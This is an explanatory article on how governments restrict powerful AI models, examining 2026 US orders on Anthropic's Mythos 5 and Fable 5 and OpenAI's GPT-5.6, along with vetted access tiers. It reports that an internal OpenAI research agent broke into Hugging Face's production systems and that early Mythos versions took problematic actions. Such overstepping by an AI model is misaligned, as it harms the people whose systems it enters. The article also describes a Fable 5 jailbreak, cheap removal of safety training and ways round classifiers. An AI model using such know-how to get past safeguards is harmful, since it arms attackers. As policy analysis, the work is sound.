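# Deployment restrictions on powerful AI models, compared with restrictions on release timing

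## What it means to restrict a deployment and to delay a release

A government that fears what a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model can do has two main ways to restrict it. A *deployment restriction* limits who may use a released model, where, for what purpose or with which functions. A *release-timing restriction* limits when the developer may release the model, and includes bans with no end date. In 2026 the United States government tried versions of both on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers.

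A model, here, is a very large file of numbers (the *weights*) that a developer produces by training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Everyone else sends requests over the internet to a company that hosts the model and returns the answers. How much a government can undo later depends largely on whether users have the file or only send requests to the company.

The usual way of describing release as a range of options comes from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, sorted systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. At one end is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. Next come gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or chat window, access through a programming interface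 (an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests), and downloadable weights. At the other end is the fully open system, where the training data and code are public too. Openness helps outside researchers study and audit a system, but it also makes misuse harder to control.

The list mixes forms of access (hosted, API and downloadable) with a timetable, staged release. OpenAI used staged release for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, putting it out in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studying the possible harms in between. Solaiman also treats the choice between gated access, for selected people, and public access as a decision separate from the form of access. The framework that most later writers start from therefore mixes the questions of how, when and to whom a model is released.

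### The stages of a release

One real case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) gives dates for the early stages of the case.

During training, outsiders cannot use the model. A government can stop the work or attach conditions to it before a finished copy exists. Current rules on training are mostly based on how much computing power it uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds impose no duties on running the model once it is trained.

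The next stage is *internal deployment*, in which the developer itself uses a model it has not released. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff at large use an early version of Mythos Preview, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. At this stage, a government can still order the developer to switch the model off, and there are no outside copies to track down unless someone has stolen the weights.

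In a *limited release*, only chosen users get access. On 7 April, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to members of its defensive security programme, *Project Glasswing*. The members were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Organisations that get a model before the public, or instead of it, are called *trusted partners*. The terms of access allowed the Glasswing partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Their access could still be revoked because the model ran on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company. But no order can undo what a partner has already learned from the model, such as where a browser's security holes are.

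*General availability* means access for anyone who signs up, subject to the provider's terms. The provider now knows much less about its users and relies more on *safeguards*, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some users will look for a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can prevent every one. A government can still order a *recall*, the withdrawal of a released model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the removal of two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers on the day the directive arrived. Such a recall does not affect models that other developers have trained on the withdrawn model's outputs. This technique, called *distillation*, can copy part of a model's ability.

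With *open weights*, the public can download the model file itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a developer that hosts its own model can still monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, cut off users, improve the safeguards and retire the model after release. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A government can take the file off websites in its own territory and prosecute people for what they do with it, but it cannot collect the copies.

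The main point of *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) is that someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. By the paper's estimate, running the largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight high-end processors, which cost $200,000 upfront, not including servers. That cost is a real barrier for a student or a small criminal gang, but hardly one for a state.

Not every model goes through all the stages, or in this order. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. The weights of the largest GPT-2 model came out 264 days after the announcement. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the first day. Weights can also leak before their planned release. According to Solaiman,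 Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

### Telling the two instruments apart

A deployment restriction treats people differently on the same day, while a release-timing restriction treats the same person differently on different days. For example, a rule that lets a hospital's security team use a model on Monday but turns away an anonymous customer that day is a deployment restriction. If the rule turns both away on Monday and admits both a month later, it is a release-timing restriction.

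Deployment restrictions usually work through *access tiers*, levels of access that each have their own users, functions and safeguards. Developers decide who gets into the higher tiers through *user vetting*, which means checking who people are and why they want access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos is offered to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biology research.

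Restrictions on release timing take two forms. A *review window* is a fixed period before release in which a government may test a model. Under *pre-release approval*, or licensing, the developer may not release the model until an authority agrees, however long that takes.

In practice, deployment restrictions and release delays often overlap, and so do the terms for them. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) spoke of a "tiered or staged access approach" as though tiers and stages were the same. In a staged release they nearly are, because the people who get early access form a tier and the same decision delays access for everyone else. When OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that general availability would follow in the coming weeks.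 In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison likewise interprets the restriction of the model to a few partners as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

Commey's economic model of release distinguishes restriction from delay by whether the developer sets a date for public release. Under "controlled access", the developer keeps the model hosted or gated and sets no date for opening it up. Under a "defender-first window", selected defenders get the model at time zero and the public gets it at a later time, τ. If τ is far enough in the future, an excluded user could not tell the two policies apart. At the opposite extreme, a ban on all users has no access tiers and differs from open release only in when it ends, so it is a delay of unknown length.

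It is still useful to consider the two parts of a mixed rule separately, because they fail in different ways. A tier fails when someone it was meant to exclude gets access, whereas a delay can be fully observed and still achieve nothing if nobody has fixed anything before it ends.

### One model under four orders

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer hosts it, has no plan to publish the weights, and plans to open it to everyone on day 1. That morning, the government issues one of four orders. The table shows who can use the model after each order.

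| Order | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | The developer's staff and any organisations it has already vetted | The same, plus those that have since passed vetting | A larger vetted group; still not the public |
| No foreign users | American staff and customers, if the developer can tell who they are; otherwise possibly nobody | The same | The same |
| 30-day wait | The developer's staff, and government testers if the wait is a review window | Anyone who signs up | Anyone who signs up |
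| Approval required | The developer's staff and the authority's testers | The same, unless approval has come | Anything from everyone to nobody outside |

Under the vetting order, the size of the group depends on how fast somebody can check applications. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, which took a lot of paperwork but reached only a tiny share of the people who write software.

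The entries for the nationality order look consistent across the row, but they all depend on the "if" in the first cell. The June 2026 directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, so the order's immediate effect was a ban on all users.

The 30-day wait is the only one of the four that lets an outsider know when access will come. From day 31 it has no effect, and a criminal can sign up along with everyone else, with only the developer's safeguards to prevent misuse. A wait of this kind can also come before a release to selected partners rather than to the public. Executive Order 14409, published as The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government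 access to a *covered frontier model*, one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that public release typically comes after that partner phase. If the example followed this scheme, the partners would have the model on day 31 and the public would still be waiting.

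Approval has the widest range of outcomes. The authority might approve the release on day 10, or never. It might also approve the release on the condition that only banks and hospitals use the model, which would turn the release-timing restriction into a deployment restriction.

The table covers only one model, and other developers will keep improving theirs during the year. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for this kind of skill, someone the vetting order still excluded on day 365 could probably download an open-weight model comparable to the restricted model as it was on day 1.

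### Which risks depend on outside users

One of the two dangers behind these rules is misuse, where a person uses the model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber skills. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. The company thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. By the time of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic cited both cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as reasons for the closed tier.

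The person who misuses a model is normally an outside user, though it could be someone who stole the weights or a dishonest employee. Restrictions on deployment and on release timing therefore both affect misuse directly.

The other danger is that a model acts outside its instructions, which can happen without any outside user. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Commey, who cites OpenAI's own investigation, the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running in cyber tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic also reported that early internal versions of Mythos Preview had taken some problematic actions. General availability probably adds to this risk, since more copies then work on more tasks with less supervision. But the risk starts when staff first give a model tools and a network connection, and a rule on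 when or to whom a company may release the model doesn't cover this internal use. Some proposals for regulation therefore target internal deployment.

### A company's choice and a government's order

Toh and Jain observe that Solaiman's gradient describes what developers decide to do with their own systems; they propose that public bodies run the tiers. There were clear cases of both developer and government decisions in 2026. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and said that even its internal safety policy did not require this. The June directive was a government order, which Anthropic obeyed while disputing the grounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirms that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

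Many restrictions fall between voluntary and mandatory. OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and said in the same announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. Yet by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In October, when the government had not published the text of its framework, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

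Engineers check identities and close accounts in the same way whether a company or a government decided on the restriction. Evidence from a company's voluntary tiers is therefore useful for judging whether tiers keep people out, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when officials choose the users. Motives also differ. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold on customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company can also drop its own restriction at any time, while under a government order it has to wait for the government to lift the order or for a court to intervene.

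## The United States restrictions on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

AI companies used to decide who could use their strongest models, but between April and July 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. The table shows who outside the companies could use three of those models on the dates when access changed.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | Anyone who signed up | Not yet released |
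| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 June | US organisations on a government list | Nobody | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | US organisations on the list, with talks about adding others | Anyone who signed up | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | Selected organisations | Anyone who signed up | Anyone who signed up |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April so that defenders could use the model first. By then the model had found thousands of serious security flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic offered the Project Glasswing partners and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits to look for more flaws, and said it was already discussing the model with US officials.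 It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The announcement alarmed some federal officials. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House then reversed course and backed some safety measures, which led to Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. David Sacks, an investor and the administration's former AI czar who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Sacks saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

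Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing's membership on the same day as the executive order. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found so far. It also said that opening Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called robust enough.

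On 2 June, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It had probably not solved this problem in seven days, and in Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision. It relied on *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though some of the affected requests were harmless.

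Mythos 5 came out for Glasswing partners on the same day as Fable 5. It was the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anyone who fully defeated those safeguards in Fable 5, which was open to the public, would therefore have access to Mythos 5's hacking capabilities.

Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. US officials also tested Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters in Miami Herald, 2026).

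### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three days after Fable 5 became public. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence before it could give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order included "deemed exports", an export-control term for passing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees there as well as customers abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

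News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reports that he did not explain why they were necessary, while Reuters reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The reports probably differ because Lutnick named a general danger, which export-control law requires, without saying what officials had found. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specific details.

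That evening Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location, so Anthropic might have managed to block use from abroad, but an address doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic could not use it to tell a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague in the same office. Under the order, serving the French engineer was a possible crime, while serving the American was lawful. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

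This explains less well why Mythos 5 also went offline, since Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. But Glasswing admitted whole organisations, including their foreign employees, and some of the newer members were outside the United States. When Commerce later let Mythos 5 return, it exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations, so it evidently did not expect those organisations to separate their staff by nationality.

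It is unclear whether officials meant to take the models away from Americans. Sacks said they had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5. If so, the shutdown gave them one of the two outcomes they had asked for. Members of the administration's camp also gave different conditions for ending the restriction. On the day of the order, an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Sacks said the next day that the order should end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The official wanted a delay to give defenders time, while Sacks wanted better safeguards, and neither aim has much to do with users' nationality.

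### The disputed jailbreak

The jailbreak report came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepts that this got past its safeguards, but the two sides disagree about how much the technique let a user do and how the company responded.

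Sacks gave his version of events on X on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly". In his view, Anthropic had put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety, after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He thought a bypass that let people operate such a weapon was almost certainly serious.

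Sacks's account is second-hand, since he no longer ran AI policy and introduced the post as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. It fits what the official told Axios, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It can also fit the earlier approval that Reuters reported, if officials changed their minds after learning of Amazon's finding. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, or a refusal, in its statement of 12 June or its later timeline.

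Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its statement on the day of the order, it said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, that the flaws were simple and already known, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Over the next two weeks, the company tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

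The company had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide range of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It said the Amazon technique got past the block on some of these requests but did not unlock the dangerous abilities that the margin was meant to keep out of reach.

If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing from attackers that this technique could have given them, because the other models stayed online. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tasks were easy. A flaw that every model can find is a poor test of whether the technique would have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the American law firm Mayer Brown relies on public reporting to describe a much more serious bypass, which unlocked the unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits.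 The case for an emergency order depends heavily on which description is correct.

Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. Some worked at companies that stood to lose access, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis.

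The government's own view is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). For the assessment of models, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. This makes it harder to see why a recall was necessary, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

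Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Fear of foreign spying would explain why the order barred foreigners better than the jailbreak does, because American criminals could use the jailbreak too.

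Others suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The restriction of an OpenAI model two weeks later is some evidence against the revenge theory, though the government sent OpenAI a request and had threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

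### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, including at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model again. Fable 5 stayed barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

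For the next five days, some organisations could use the more dangerous version of the model while nobody could buy the safer one. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of named users more than they trusted classifiers. The list was narrower than Glasswing had been. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of the approved organisations were American, so the partners in other countries were still waiting.

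For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. According to Anthropic, the behaviour had not been dangerous, and the classifier makes the product somewhat worse by flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

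Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards before a broad release, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint work. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the order added.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first two. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they might have had a more useful argument about specific criteria instead of arguing over whether the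 word "serious" applied.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Although the legal requirement had ended, the company was still not choosing its users entirely on its own. It had already planned to consult officials about expanding access before the order was issued.

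### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Sol was the most capable, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began by giving access to about 20 partner customers. It had told officials who was participating but did not name the customers publicly.

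The word "shared" does not specify who made the choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more candid with his staff, telling them the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information repeated in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the highest cyber threshold in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. The preview also restricted access to Terra, but concern about new hacking skills is a weaker reason for restricting that model, because OpenAI described its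 performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market.

CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three would be public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases rested entirely with the companies.

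The preview meant a short delay for the public. OpenAI did not have to withdraw the models from anyone and could tell customers to expect them within weeks, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a product they had already started using, with no date for its return.

### Who chose the users after June

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (17 July 2026) reported that the government had begun to dictate which companies could use new models, citing two people familiar with the matter. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. According to one source, the White House would also use it to decide which companies could have new models. One person also said that future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. This requirement would cover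 both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. Constantin reported the same the next day but relied on CNBC's sources, so the second article is not independent confirmation.

A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. This accurately describes the executive order, but it poorly describes what companies faced by then. In the same week, Kessler reminded Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the order's voluntary path. After the June letter, no company could dismiss that remark. A developer in that position may submit its list of partners even if no official has ordered it to.

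On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had been defending the order against Anthropic five weeks earlier, warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules that others did not follow.

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing new models by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but would not say what was in it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes critics' worry that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models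 remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September, and Conner found it unpublished in October. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much say officials had over later models.

Access tiers remained in use after the June dispute. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers, covering Mythos 5.1 and two less specialised models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Glasswing's members moved into a tier called Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 later kept the same split as in June.

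### How far the case can be generalised

The case is good evidence of how a deployment restriction works in practice. Anthropic withdrew a hosted model from every customer within hours of an order and began restoring it worldwide the day after the order ended. It could not separate its users by nationality at short notice. Another developer that lets people sign up without proof of citizenship would probably have the same problem.

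The case provides very little evidence about whether the order improved safety. There is no comparison group to suggest what people would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days, so it is not possible to tell whether the order prevented any attacks. GPT-5.6 cannot serve as a comparison because the government restricted it too. Other capable models stayed online throughout, so even if no attacks had occurred in June, that would not have shown that the order worked. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have built the new classifier without the order. Sacks's account implies that it would not have, while Anthropic says only that it moved quickly.

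These events involved one government and two companies over about four weeks, and the government was already in court with one of the companies. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the order look unnecessary, and much of the government's side comes from anonymous officials. The same order might have gone quite differently under a published procedure, or against a company on better terms with the administration.

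## The case for access tiers and vetted users

Whether a model's answer does harm can depend on who receives it. A security engineer may want working attack code to check that a patch works, while a criminal wants the same code to attack unpatched machines. A provider that offers everyone the same version of a model has to help both or refuse both. Supporters of access tiers think a provider can do better by finding out who is asking.

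OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined a follow-up request to attack a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of people who protect critical infrastructure, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service.

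### From application to suspension

A small company that tests its clients' security by trying to break into their systems might want to use Anthropic's strongest models for the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the company would have to do.

An administrator first proves who is applying by giving Anthropic the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own photo identity document and sometimes a live selfie. The firm then describes its work and supports this with evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw or a recognised accreditation. A small firm with neither can show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and has a recent report or client reference. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn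 profile usually isn't enough.

Anthropic then decides on the tier. This firm would probably want Red Team Access, which lets up to 75 people run authorised break-in tests and develop exploits. If it qualifies only for the lower tier, Defense Access, it can use that while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

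The firm also needs a second approval, because by default members may work only on their own systems. For client work, it would register a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients receive finished reports but not the raw output.

Anthropic also requires the firm to attest that it uses phishing-resistant login methods, controls its staff's devices and runs background checks. These conditions guard against the theft of an approved account and misuse by an employee. By default, Anthropic keeps data on what members do with the models and has people review the automated warnings. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. If the firm gives access to more people than its tier allows, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

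The checks establish who an applicant is more reliably than what the applicant will do. A passport and a company register are strong evidence of identity, but Anthropic relies largely on the firm's word about its security controls, and nobody can verify an intention. Logging and the power to suspend access are meant for cases where Anthropic trusted the wrong applicant.

### One model with different safeguards

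A provider can create access tiers without training separate models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards. A customer using them for ordinary coding would have noticed little difference.

The safeguards can also differ by subject. Anthropic's verification programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a tester cleared to attack power-grid software still gets no extra help with virology. Biologists have had good reason to complain. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash among AI researchers over Fable 5's rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5, a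 weaker model. It promised to make Fable usable for this work through trusted access.

OpenAI restricts its models with filters that screen requests and with refusals trained into the models. Its security programme, Daybreak, has a tier for each kind of restriction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work, which at that time meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

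OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them and the Blue version 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference for these requests, and nearly all the restriction came from the model's own refusals. Blue may still be a large improvement for the everyday defensive work it is meant for, which this test did not cover.

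The test measured willingness to comply, and the tiers differ much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but Sol did better on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, and on a harder exploit benchmark at its standard length. Daybreak Red's members therefore mainly gain a model that no longer refuses their requests. This makes the scheme cheap to run, but it also means much of the dangerous skill is already in the public product, behind its safeguards.

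Vetting users does not prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk as well as the risk of misuse. It urges Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a separate check reviews risky actions before the model carries them out. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November announcement of its next security model, presents staying within the scope researchers set as one of the model's main features.

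### The current schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares the cybersecurity tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations, with separate approval | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing |
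| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic and OpenAI initially took very different approaches to access. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to anyone who could prove a defensive purpose (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Their approaches have since become more similar. All three of Anthropic's tiers now include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply for access. OpenAI has become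 more cautious with its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, which went first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

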